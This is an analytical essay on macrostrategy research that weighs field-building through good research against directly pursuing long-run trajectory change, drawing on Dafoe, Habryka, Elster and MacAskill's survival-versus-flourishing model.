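# Research Output as a Route to Field-Building, Compared with Explicit Trajectory-Change Goals

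## What is being compared

Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale issues matter most for the long-term future of humanity, and on what to do about them. According to *Macrostrategy*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it, and it was a core focus of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford that has since closed. The EA Forum is an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Macrostrategy researchers and their funders have to decide which projects to take on. One answer is that a researcher should produce the best work she can, because good work draws other able people into the subject. Another is that she should pick every project by its expected effect on the path civilisation takes over the very long run.

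*Macrostrategy research*, a career guide published in May 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on socially useful careers, lists several of the field's broad questions. How might an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) play out? Who should govern the resources of space if civilisation expands there? Should people who want a better future concentrate on avoiding bad outcomes at all? Such questions are usually several steps removed from any policy, and researchers often cannot check their answers against events.

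Very few people work on them. 80,000 Hours puts the number doing dedicated, AI-relevant macrostrategy research at "probably only dozens". That is a guess, and it depends on where one draws the boundary. The work has no agreed name, it overlaps with what used to be called "global priorities research", and some people at grantmakers, think tanks and AI companies do it part-time. Even on a generous count, a few recruits make a visible difference. Five more people would enlarge a field of fifty by a tenth.

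### Field-building

Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or standing of the people working on a problem. The EA Forum's *Field-building* entry includes both influencing existing fields and starting new ones. Its examples include scholarships, conferences and payments that release academics from teaching. Some funders call this work capacity-building. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, has a capacity-building team. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of that team, describes its goal as roughly to increase the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes.

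Philanthropists outside this circle use the term somewhat differently. Bridgespan's *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020) defines a field as the individuals and organisations working on a common social problem, and explicitly excludes academic disciplines. Macrostrategy does not fit neatly into either category, because its members form a research community but many of them also want to change what governments and companies do. A recruit may therefore contribute a paper, a grant programme or a new organisation.

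AI safety, the effort to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, is a neighbouring field that has grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Some of that growth came from fellowships, courses and student groups, and some from the public interest that followed the arrival of powerful language models. The totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

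Separating them requires the counterfactual share, the fraction of an observed change that would not have happened without the cause in question. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. Many of those 1,000 would probably have joined the field anyway, so 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join. That comes to roughly 100 careers attributable to BlueDot, which has a staff of seven.

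The 7,000 and the 1,000 are counts, but the 10% is an assumption, which 80,000 Hours presents as cautious. The result is proportional to it, so 2% would give 20 careers and 30% would give 300. Counterfactual shares can also overlap. If someone needed both a course and a mentor's encouragement to join, the course and the mentor each have a 100% share in that career, and adding the two shares counts that person twice.

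### Trajectory change

The philosopher Nick Beckstead set out the idea of a trajectory change in 2013, in a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Trajectory change* entry. He suggested picturing the world's development as a set of graphs that plot things that matter over time, such as wealth, available technology, happiness, or how well things are going overall. A trajectory change is a slight or significant shift in the course of those lines. Beckstead distinguished it from speeding up development, which brings about the same future sooner. He gave preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, as a large example, and the destruction of a species of dolphin that people love as a small one.

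The philosopher William MacAskill gave the term a narrower meaning in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and he returned to it in a comment on Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023). In that work Toby Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, which in his model equals a product:

V = v̄ × τ

Here V is the value of humanity's future, v̄ is its average value over time, and τ (tau) is how long it lasts. Suppose civilisation produces an average of 10 units of value per century for 1,000 centuries, or 10,000 units in total. Raising the average to 11 adds 1,000 units, and so does adding 100 centuries at the old average. MacAskill calls only the increase in the average a positive trajectory change. He calls the increase in duration "ensuring civilisational survival".

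The arithmetic treats the two improvements alike, but MacAskill separates them because their relative importance depends on what else one believes. If the future will contain more bad than good, extending it makes matters worse, while raising its average value still helps. If any civilisation that survives will very likely converge on the right values, improving the average can add little, and survival matters most. He also thinks that duration is close to all-or-nothing (humanity either dies out within about a thousand years or lasts for billions), whereas average value could fall anywhere between the worst and best possible.

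Beckstead treats preventing extinction as the extreme case of a trajectory change, while MacAskill does not count it as one at all. The wiki entry defines a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, and it includes reducing existential risk. William Kiely, a reader of the EA Forum, objected that risk reduction does not seem to meet this definition. For extinction, at least, it does, because extinction sets humanity's value to zero at every later date, and averting it therefore changes the total at all of those dates. Kiely's other objection is harder to answer. A change might lower welfare for a few decades but leave civilisation better prepared for a dangerous period. Most people would say that such a change had improved the trajectory, but it fails a test that requires improvement at every point.

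Catastrophes that leave people alive are also hard to classify. Suppose that AI systems take permanent control and run a lasting civilisation of their own. If "civilisation" is read broadly enough to include theirs, its duration is about what it would have been, but its average value has changed. Under the split into average value and duration, this is a trajectory change, and probably a terrible one. Yet MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes "Surviving" from "Flourishing" and classes permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. Ord would also count the permanent rule of a mistaken moral system as an existential catastrophe, if the loss is large enough.

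*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also draws its line at catastrophe, and gives the most exact version of the split. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Write b for the baseline, in which someone wastes the time or money at her disposal, and x for the action she is considering. Then

impact of x = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

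The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the term after it is the trajectory impact. In an example from the same paper, forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without that government has a value of 100 and we ignore every other risk, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Someone who looked only at the probability of catastrophe would favour this plan, even though it lowers the future's expected value by four units.

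From here on, trajectory change means a lasting change in how well civilisation goes over the long run. Preventing extinction counts separately unless a source says otherwise. A permanent AI takeover that leaves some civilisation running is a trajectory change, as are a dictatorship that never ends and a lasting improvement much smaller than either. Counting extinction separately does not imply that it is more or less important.

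### Two rules for choosing projects

Research output and field-building are means, while trajectory change is an aim that a piece of research may or may not serve. Asking whether the means or the aim is better makes little sense, like asking whether a doctor should prefer surgery or health. Someone who cares only about the long-run path of civilisation could reasonably spend her life on either research or field-building. However, two rules for deciding what to do next can conflict.

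Under the **research-first approach**, a person chooses projects by the quality and importance of the research, and expects the field to grow as a by-product. Under the **trajectory-first approach**, she chooses projects, whether or not they are research, by their expected effect on the long-run path of civilisation.

The research-first approach relies on a distinction between a project's research product and its by-product effects. The product is the written answer, proof, dataset or tool that the project delivers. The by-product effects are whatever else the project does for the field, such as training, credibility and recruitment. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, built a model of research impact around these wider effects. The effects do not come automatically. 80,000 Hours notes that an academic can spend most of her time on research and still train dozens of students, but that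 one who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent.

The research-first approach also differs from following one's curiosity, because it requires the question to be important. A staff member at Forethought, a macrostrategy research group, warns in a comment on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* that the group may not suit people who do their best work when driven purely by curiosity.

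Suppose a philosopher with a year of funding is choosing between two papers. One would examine which decisions about the legal rights of digital beings (AI systems or simulated minds that may have interests) would be hard to reverse. The other would refine an argument in population ethics that dozens of philosophers have already refined. Under the research-first rule, she would write about digital beings because the question is more important and has had less attention. She would choose the same paper under the trajectory-first rule, because the decisions could last for a very long time and the people making them might use her analysis.

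The case has a precedent. 80,000 Hours credits Bostrom and Carl Shulman, another researcher of large-scale questions, with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and notes that "AI welfare" is now on the agenda at the AI company Anthropic. That sequence fits either rule. It does not show how much of this outcome depended on their work, since other people might have raised the question as AI systems grew more lifelike.

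The same philosopher might instead be choosing between two other projects. She could write an ambitious theoretical paper on whether civilisations that survive long enough tend to converge on similar values. Or she could spend the year with lawyers and diplomats, pressing for a clause in a treaty on space resources that would require later governments to reauthorise the treaty or let it lapse. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists such clauses among the ways to postpone irreversible decisions. The research-first rule clearly favours the paper, because the treaty work would yield no new idea and possibly no publication.

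Under the trajectory-first rule, she estimates the chance that governments adopt the treaty clause, how much of that chance depends on her, the chance that the clause still has force when it matters, and the value of the difference it would then make. In this example, with invented figures, the treaty work comes to 6 units and the paper's answer alone is worth 2. She must then add the paper's by-product effects, because people it draws into the field may go on to change the long-run path themselves. If she values those effects at less than 4 units, she works on the treaty, and if she values them at more than 4, she writes the same paper that a research-first colleague would have written.

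Whether the two rules diverge in practice therefore depends a good deal on how many capable people good research attracts who would not have come otherwise, and on what they do once they arrive. It also depends on how reliable estimates like the 6 and the 2 are. If they are mostly noise, a philosopher who cares only about the long-run trajectory might serve that aim better by ignoring them and following the research-first rule. She could also use each rule where it works best, choosing her subject by its bearing on the long-run future and then choosing among papers within that subject by their quality. If her estimates are even roughly right, however, the research-first rule has a drawback, because it never leads her to consider the treaty, a fellowship programme, or anything else that is not research.

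## The argument that good research builds a field as a by-product

The philosopher choosing between a treaty and a paper needed to know what the paper was worth apart from its answer. Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance* that in the neighbouring field of AI governance, most of the value of research is of this kind. That field studies how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI. Like macrostrategy, it is young and tries to prepare for decisions nobody has yet had to make.

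### Dafoe's two-stage model

Dafoe works backwards from the important decisions that AI researchers, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state will at some point make. In the first stage of his model, research creates what he calls assets, and in the second, those assets can help people make these decisions well. He counts technical solutions and strategic insights as assets, but also a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to get a hearing.

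In what Dafoe calls the product model, funding research is valuable mainly because it produces written answers to specific important questions. The model suits applied problems where everyone knows in advance what success would look like, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Dafoe thinks many people hold this view partly because researchers encourage it. Grant applications need a concrete story about results, and researchers' careers depend heavily on publications.

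His alternative, the field building model, adds five further assets. Research brings different kinds of expertise to bear on AI governance, makes researchers more competent, and gives authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. It also enlarges the field's networks, access to talent and capacity to take on junior people, and it screens, trains, credentials and places them.

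Dafoe estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. This is a judgement, since he shows no calculation and it is hard to see what data he could have used. The figure also includes benefits other than recruitment, such as the competence a researcher gains by writing a paper, even if the paper attracts nobody. Someone could therefore accept Dafoe's estimate and still doubt that good papers bring in many new people.

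He thinks the product matters more in AI safety but still accounts for less than half of the value. He also expects the product model to fit AI governance better as particular problems become urgent and need a written solution. The extreme case would be drafting the constitution of an important new institution. Governments have passed AI laws since 2020, so by his reasoning the 80% should now be lower, at least for research relevant to those laws.

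Dafoe ranks written answers so low because he doubts that anyone can write the right ones early enough. His main example is the international control of AI. The possible situations differ in which governments are strong, what the dangers are and where anyone could exert control, so he predicts that a plan written many years ahead will almost certainly fail. Trying to write one still teaches the planner a lot. Dafoe says he has learned things about the problem that he would find hard to put into a paper but could apply to a particular situation when it arose.

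Dafoe draws a historical parallel with nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. When governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, technical details, American opinion and the quirks of a handful of people. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch then distorted it and advocated it poorly. Dafoe concludes that a field should have a wide range of experts ready, with trusted access to people in power. The parallel only partly supports him, because Wells's contribution was a written product, and by Dafoe's own account it influenced Szilard many years later.

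### Why he still recommends aiming at good papers

Dafoe thinks that even if most of the value of research lies in wider assets, such as training and networks, the best way to obtain them may "ironically" still be to emphasise good research products. He compares this with public funding of basic science. Governments award grants and fellowships primarily on the merits of the research, but typically justify the spending by its by-products, such as national expertise, talent networks, spin-off businesses and the capacity to absorb cutting-edge science.

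Dafoe doesn't explain at length why selecting for merit would produce these by-products, but some reasons are easy to see. Junior researchers learn to do good work by helping with it. Supervisors find out how able they are by watching them attempt something difficult. Outsiders respect a field largely for its results. Each of these benefits depends on somebody seriously trying to answer the research question.

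The argument also assumes that researchers share their work publicly, because work that people never see can't draw them into a field or help train them. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy*, a discussion on the EA Forum, participants tried to work out who first argued that patient philanthropists should invest their money instead of giving it away immediately. One recalled that people had made the point years earlier in private discussions and correspondence. Another asked him to post any other unpublished insights so that people who hadn't been there wouldn't have to rediscover them.

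In the same discussion, one participant defended a macrostrategy paper on grounds close to Dafoe's view. Readers were debating how much Leopold Aschenbrenner's paper on economic growth and existential risk should change their minds about whether faster growth is good. The participant hadn't changed their mind much but still thought the paper was a great contribution, because it modelled one aspect of the question thoroughly and seemed to impress academic economists, which could help build ties with their discipline. They expected to have learned a lot after 10 to 100 papers like it. The claim about economists rests on the participant's reading of a few reactions.

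In macrostrategy, however, it is often hard to separate the product of research from its by-products. 80,000 Hours traces the field of wild animal welfare to researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who considered whether the subject offered an unusually large opportunity to do good. When researchers find that a problem deserves more attention, most of the value of that finding comes from people then working on the problem. An evaluator who credits the paper once for the insight and again for the recruits counts much of the same benefit twice. A figure like 80% therefore means less in macrostrategy than in AI governance.

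### From a paper to a larger field

To enlarge a field, a paper must first persuade able readers that progress on the problem is possible. Many people agree that the long-term future is important but see no way to study it. Macrostrategy papers often fail to persuade them because researchers can seldom check the papers' conclusions against events, and readers who can't tell progress from speculation have little reason to change careers.

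An interested reader then needs a problem to work on. A narrow paper usually leaves an obvious gap. If a growth model omits a variable, for instance, a doctoral student can add it. A sweeping essay may excite more people but leave them without a manageable task. The participant who praised Aschenbrenner's paper would rather have ten thorough studies of sub-questions than ten shallow takes on a big question, even if eight of the studies prove useless, because other researchers can build on the remaining two. However, the sub-questions that are easiest to answer may have little to do with anything important.

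The newcomer must also convince a supervisor, an employer or a funder that the move is justified, and credible earlier work helps. Such work can also give its authors access to decision-makers. According to 80,000 Hours, the office of the UN Secretary-General invited Toby Ord to advise it after he wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. But credibility doesn't always carry over from one audience to another. An argument that satisfies philosophers may not persuade economists, and before acting, governments tend to want a more explicit case than effective altruists do.

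Someone then has to train the newcomers and find out which of them are good. Macrostrategy looks weakest at this step. 80,000 Hours says the field has very few organisations, tiny teams and highly selective employers, and warns that newcomers won't always find more experienced researchers to guide them. One mentor in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy* admitted that they regularly got questions that were really about statistics, couldn't answer them, and knew nobody easily available who could. The same mentor complained that people in the community call someone "promising" or "impressive" much more often than they name a specific skill, which suggests that the screening is poor too.

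Finally, some recruits have to stay long enough to supervise others. If none do, the founders must train everybody, and growth stops when they run out of time. Recruits may leave for better-paid work, or stay but prefer doing their own research. Nobody will know for several years whether this step has worked.

The least likely step in a chain like this limits how many readers join the field. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader has an 80% chance of completing each of the first four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth, finding training and a post. Her chance of completing all five is 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4%. A better paper might raise one of the 80% chances to 100%, which would raise the overall chance to about 5%. Enough new posts to double the 10% would raise it to about 8%. In a field with so few jobs, founding a research group may therefore do more for growth than improving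 a paper. Even for someone who only wants to do research, it matters a good deal whether she works somewhere that can hire and train juniors.

### How much one paper might add

The recruitment that a paper causes can be written as a product of four factors:

gain = people moved × years they stay × counterfactual share × relative productivity

People moved is the average number of people who enter the field with the paper as one of their reasons. The counterfactual share here is the fraction of their time in the field that they would not have spent there without the paper. Relative productivity compares their yearly output with that of the paper's author.

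In an illustration with invented numbers, one paper in five brings one person into the field, who stays for five years and does 60% as much per year as the paper's author. Without the paper, that person would have spent only half as long in the field. The average gain is 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 researcher-years per paper. If the paper took a year to write, recruitment adds a little under four months of work at the author's level to that year's output.

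The 0.3 researcher-years from recruitment are small beside Dafoe's estimate. If the paper's answer is worth the year that went into it, by-products would have to be worth four researcher-years to make up 80% of the total. The other 3.7 might come from the remaining assets, such as the author's greater competence and the standing of the field's experts. If they don't, the invented numbers are too low, Dafoe's 80% is too high, or answers are worth far less than the time people spend on them. Recruitment alone would reach 80% if the answer were worth only about four weeks of a researcher's time.

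None of the four factors is well known, and errors in them multiply. A pessimist might choose 0.05 × 3 × 0.2 × 0.5, which gives 0.015 researcher-years, while an optimist might choose 1 × 8 × 0.7 × 0.9, which gives about 5, more than 300 times as many. The factors are also connected, because the readers a paper moves most easily are often already looking for a way into the field, and many of them would soon have found another way in.

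The average number of people recruited per paper can also mislead. If a hundred papers together bring in twenty people, the average is 0.2 per paper, even if all twenty came because of one paper. In that case the typical paper brings in nobody, and a researcher who puts research first should care mostly about her chance of writing an exceptional one.

A student recruited by the paper this year may also need three years before she contributes much. If work loses 20% of its value for every year of delay, because the important decisions are getting closer, the 0.3 shrinks to about 0.1. If researchers will be able to do much more useful work later, once they understand the problem better, the delay does less harm and could even help. According to the multiplier argument, recruiting an equally able person yields more than doing the work oneself for the same time. Someone who accepts this would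 also compare the gain with what a year of deliberate recruiting achieves.

### Research that aims to look legitimate

People who believe that by-products matter more than answers may start to choose research for its effect on an audience. Oliver Habryka thought this had already happened in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, explained why his team was closing a Berkeley workspace that 500 to 600 people had used. He wrote that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were primarily trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit", and that many good people noticed this and felt deceived. In his view, researchers argued about a project's secondary effects when they should have been asking whether it helped to align an AI. He added that a lot of people he had once considered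 promising now felt an urge to stay away from the community.

If Habryka is right, respectable-looking research could attract more people without increasing the gain to the field. Suppose it attracts twice as many people as in the example above, but the most able stay away and the newcomers are half as productive. The gain is still 0.3 researcher-years, and the paper itself is worse.

Readers on LessWrong disputed how common the problem was. One guessed that 10–20% of the field was working mainly for legitimacy. Habryka replied that the figure was around 70%, measured by funding and full-time people. A safety researcher at DeepMind said that such work took up about 10% of the effort of two teams there, or 20% during a project that collected examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and defended it as a good thing to do. Some years earlier he had argued that knowing how to align AI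 systems is no use if the people who build them ignore the solution.

These figures are impressions, since nobody in the exchange had counted projects or followed up with the people who stayed away. Some of the disagreement may also have come from different ideas of who belongs to the field, and Habryka suspected that part of his reaction was alienation from a community that was becoming more professional. The participants were closer on substance than on numbers. Habryka agreed that it is reasonable for someone to explain to other AI researchers why alignment matters, but he objected to most of the field doing it. He thought that people slip easily from explaining a problem to seeking status.

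The social theorist Jon Elster gives a more general reason to expect trouble. *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983, online 2016), discusses mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. For example, trying to be spontaneous prevents spontaneity. Elster calls the temptation to bring about such states on purpose the moral fallacy of by-products. He also describes an intellectual fallacy, in which we observe such a state and assume that somebody planned it. A person who credits a field's respectability to a campaign for it may be making this mistake.

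Elster (1986) applied the idea to politics in *The Market and the Forum*. Taking part in politics can educate people and give them self-respect, but these benefits disappear if they become the main purpose. The Chartists, who campaigned for voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect because they believed they might win. Science, which Elster puts in the same class, can be deeply satisfying to people who have an independent goal, such as "getting it right".

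Elster's argument fits some of Dafoe's assets better than others. It fits intellectual authority best, because people tend to grant authority to those who seem to care about the truth rather than those who seem to want authority. Elster's chapter covers self-defeating attempts to impress other people. But a group can deliberately hire an economist, run a fellowship or screen applicants without defeating its purpose. Growth in numbers may often be a by-product of research, but it isn't *essentially* one. Elster therefore gives researchers a reason not to chase prestige, but his argument doesn't justify waiting for papers to do what a fellowship could do directly.

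Some planning is possible even for prestige. Elster distinguishes praising an institution's side effects afterwards from publicly citing them beforehand as the reason to create it. He thinks Alexis de Tocqueville could coherently praise American democracy for its by-products because he was judging it after the fact and from a distance, but the constitution-makers could not coherently have used the same by-products as their public justification. Science funding appears to avoid this problem by dividing the work. A minister defends the budget by pointing to trained graduates, while the chemist is only trying to understand a reaction. A funder of macrostrategy could likewise value research for its effect on the field but judge each proposal only on its importance and quality. This stops working once researchers notice that the funder rewards visibility.

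A researcher might also produce work that only looks disinterested. Elster treats such faking as a serious objection to his view and tries to answer it. If Habryka is right that good people can tell the difference, faking fails with the readers field-builders most want to attract, though it may fool others for a while.

People who follow the research-first approach choose projects for their importance and quality, so the legitimacy objection applies mainly to those who claim to follow it but actually choose projects for how they will look. The two can be hard to tell apart, even for the researchers themselves. The participant who argued for thorough work on narrow questions gave both kinds of reason, saying that it enables further progress and that it better meets outsiders' standards of excellence. These motives conflict when making a paper respectable would require leaving out the claim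 its author thinks most important. An author who leaves it out is no longer following the research-first approach.

### Fields that leave their founders' questions

Recruits also have their own ideas about what to study. *Two Cheers for Academic Strategy Research* (2024) reports a complaint from business schools about strategic management, an academic field that its leading figures meant to improve the way people run organisations. In 2020 Dan Schendel, one of those figures, wrote with colleagues that the field's research "has strayed from this focal purpose", and that its lack of practical relevance threatened its legitimacy. Others had voiced similar concerns since at least 2005, and early advocates of nanotechnology made a comparable complaint about their own field. These complaints show that a field can acquire journals and doctoral programmes and still disappoint the people who built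 it, though they do not show how much of its work has lost its use.

Growth makes this more likely. If fifty founders recruit a hundred people, the newcomers will outnumber them and soon be reviewing the papers and making the appointments. Dafoe's advice may add to the risk. He wants the community working on AI's long-term risks to be a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island. Those connections bring in expertise, but also other disciplines' views of what counts as a good question. Habryka complained in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that his community was adopting the status hierarchy of machine learning, which he did not trust.

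The formula needs a fifth factor to allow for this: the fraction of the recruits' work that stays on questions the founders would think important. If that fraction is 0.4, the gain of 0.3 researcher-years falls to 0.12. Recruits can also do harm, which may make the gain negative. Habryka thought, though he was quite uncertain, that ideas from AI alignment and the communities around it had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have hastened the technology that worried him.

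Founders can also be wrong about which questions matter. One answer in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy* counts as progress that, since 2015, effective altruists have taken up a much wider range of causes and moved from an early focus on one picture of superintelligence to more varied views about AI. 80,000 Hours similarly welcomes the expansion of work on AI risk beyond misalignment to AI-assisted pandemics and the gradual disempowerment of people. A founder who cared only about the original question would have seen these changes as a loss of direction. But if nobody can foresee which decisions will matter, as Dafoe argues, a field is more valuable when its members can move to new questions.

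The reason people moved therefore matters. A sensible founder would want researchers to drop a question they discovered was badly posed, but would have reason to complain if they dropped it because journals reward something else. Critics of strategic management have proposed changing these rewards, including by encouraging doctoral research that starts from phenomena instead of theory and by giving articles in top journals less weight relative to external grants and books. Macrostrategy has only a handful of funders and small research groups, which could change what they reward faster than a large academic discipline could. But because there are so few, a mistake by two or three of them about what is important could misdirect much of the field.

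## The argument for making trajectory change the main objective

The essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes the fullest case for trying to improve civilisation's long-run path directly, instead of only trying to avert catastrophe. MacAskill cautiously concludes that work on improving the futures in which humanity survives is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. His summary of the essays for Forethought's newsletter, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, goes slightly further and suggests that flourishing should maybe be the main focus.

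### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill's model has two quantities, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F), which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls P and K. S covers catastrophes this century, and F is a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F. A permanent AI takeover counts against S, so the figures below don't follow the definition of trajectory change used elsewhere in these sections.

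Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, assigns a value of 100% to a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, and counts a future as a catastrophe if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10% as an illustration, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would alone add 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would instead add 72 points (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Doing both would add 18 points (0.2 × 0.9) beyond the sum of these two gains. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk.

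The ratio of 36 is a product of two odds:

ratio = S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F = 4 × 9

The ratio exceeds 1 whenever S is larger than F, so the claim about scale means that humanity is closer to certain survival than to the best feasible future. With S at 99% and F at 1%, the ratio is 9,801. With S at 65% and F at 50%, the least favourable case that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, it is 1.9. They lean towards a ratio of around 100.

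These ratios compare whole problems, and no project will solve either one. If a year's work can remove the same small fraction of each problem, the right ratio is 36. If it can add one percentage point to either S or F, flourishing is ahead by a factor of only S/F, which is 8. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the proportional assumption, but nobody knows which is closer to what a year's work can do.

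People disagree about S partly because they disagree about the danger. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written discussion held during the EA Forum's March 2025 debate week on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive. One guest, Greg Colbourn, thought there was about a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments enforced a global moratorium on advanced AI, which he advocates. If S is 10% and F is also 10%, the ratio is 1, and flourishing has no advantage in scale. Colbourn added that if extinction is near and likely, trajectory work won't have time to make a difference.

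The guests also used different definitions. The debate's organisers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at 1% to 5%, assuming a civilisation run by AI counts as such life. He pointed out that, on this definition, most work on AI alignment is work on improving futures in which "we" survive, which is not how people usually present it.

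Estimates of F depend heavily on what a person values. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a wonderful society that stays in the solar system forgoes nearly all possible value, because about 10²² stars are within reach. MacAskill found this hard to accept in the symposium. He imagined choosing between that society for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size. The gamble has twice the expected size, but taking it seemed problematic to him. If value has a low ceiling, he would put the solar-system society more than halfway to the maximum. Someone who expected most surviving futures to be that good would put F above 50%, and with S at 80% the ratio would fall below 4.

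A low ceiling on value also weakens the case for survival work. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, but a hell ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad. If goodness is bounded but badness is not, a tiny chance of a vast hell outweighs every likely utopia, and humanity's survival has negative expected value. On this view, the most valuable work might be making the worst futures less bad, which is also a form of trajectory change.

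### Which futures survival work saves

The simple product also assumes that F is 10% however we come to survive. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this, because a world that comes close to catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. In their illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is still 10% and the risk is still 20%. But if somebody's work has averted a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world is badly run. The expected value of F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so averting the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the simple product implies.

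They also give a counterargument. If software can get far more out of a computer than we now think, AI takeover is more likely, but the best futures are also better, so the worlds at greater risk of takeover are also more worth saving. They find this argument less convincing and call the matter debatable.

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth at over 50%, provided that most other mammals survive. If no other species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction loses perhaps 75% of its apparent value. Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher who took part in the symposium, was less confident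 about the other species. He thought that human-like technological culture might be an evolutionary accident, in which case a pandemic that killed everyone could end intelligent life on Earth for good.

### Is everything except catastrophe a detail?

Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Maxipok, using the world government described earlier as an example of how following the rule can lead to the worse option. The rule would be safe to follow if futures fell into two clusters, one near zero value and one near some very high value, and no action could move the future out of those clusters. A decision-maker could then ignore differences between futures that avoid existential catastrophe.

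Bostrom gave a reason to expect this. He thought that many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best track over time. A society that achieves 1% of possible value would then end up with perhaps 90%. If he is right, F is already high.

An economic version of the argument holds that people's wants for themselves run out, while their wish to do good does not, or does so more slowly. As people become enormously rich, they would therefore spend almost all their extra wealth on doing good, even if they care about it only slightly. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers several replies. Some selfish wants never run out collectively, because any number of people can want to be the richest person alive. People may also energetically pursue a mistaken morality, for example by filling the galaxy with temples. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could avoid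 hearing them.

These replies show that convergence on the good isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Civilisations might also converge on the same mediocre arrangement because competition between cultures pushes them towards it. F would then stay low, and the problem would remain as large as MacAskill thinks, but nobody could do anything about it. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that future people will probably understand such pressures well enough to coordinate against them. That is optimistic, since people today understand several harmful kinds of competition and still engage in them.

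Another defence of the two clusters is that the best use of resources might produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. Almost every future would then have either nearly all the possible value or nearly none. The evidence is thin, and *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether the best use is that much better. In one survey of people's most intense experiences, over half the respondents rated the top one at least twice as intense as the second, which suggests that the best experiences might be far better than ordinary ones. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus.

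Even a gap that large would not produce two clusters if different groups controlled different parts of space. If groups that use resources in the best way hold 30% of the stars, the future is worth roughly 30% of its maximum, and raising their share to 31% improves it without preventing any catastrophe. I find this the most persuasive reply because it works even if the best use of resources really is that much better than every other use.

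It also makes trajectory work sound like a struggle for power. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, suggested in the symposium that trajectory changes are "just longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, a view he himself called cynical and oversimplified. He thought this view favoured changes that reallocate power only in the distant future, because almost nobody competes for power that far ahead. MacAskill tries to avoid the struggle by aiming for what he calls viatopia rather than a particular utopia. Viatopia is a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In it, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after reflection.

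### Ord's four kinds of change

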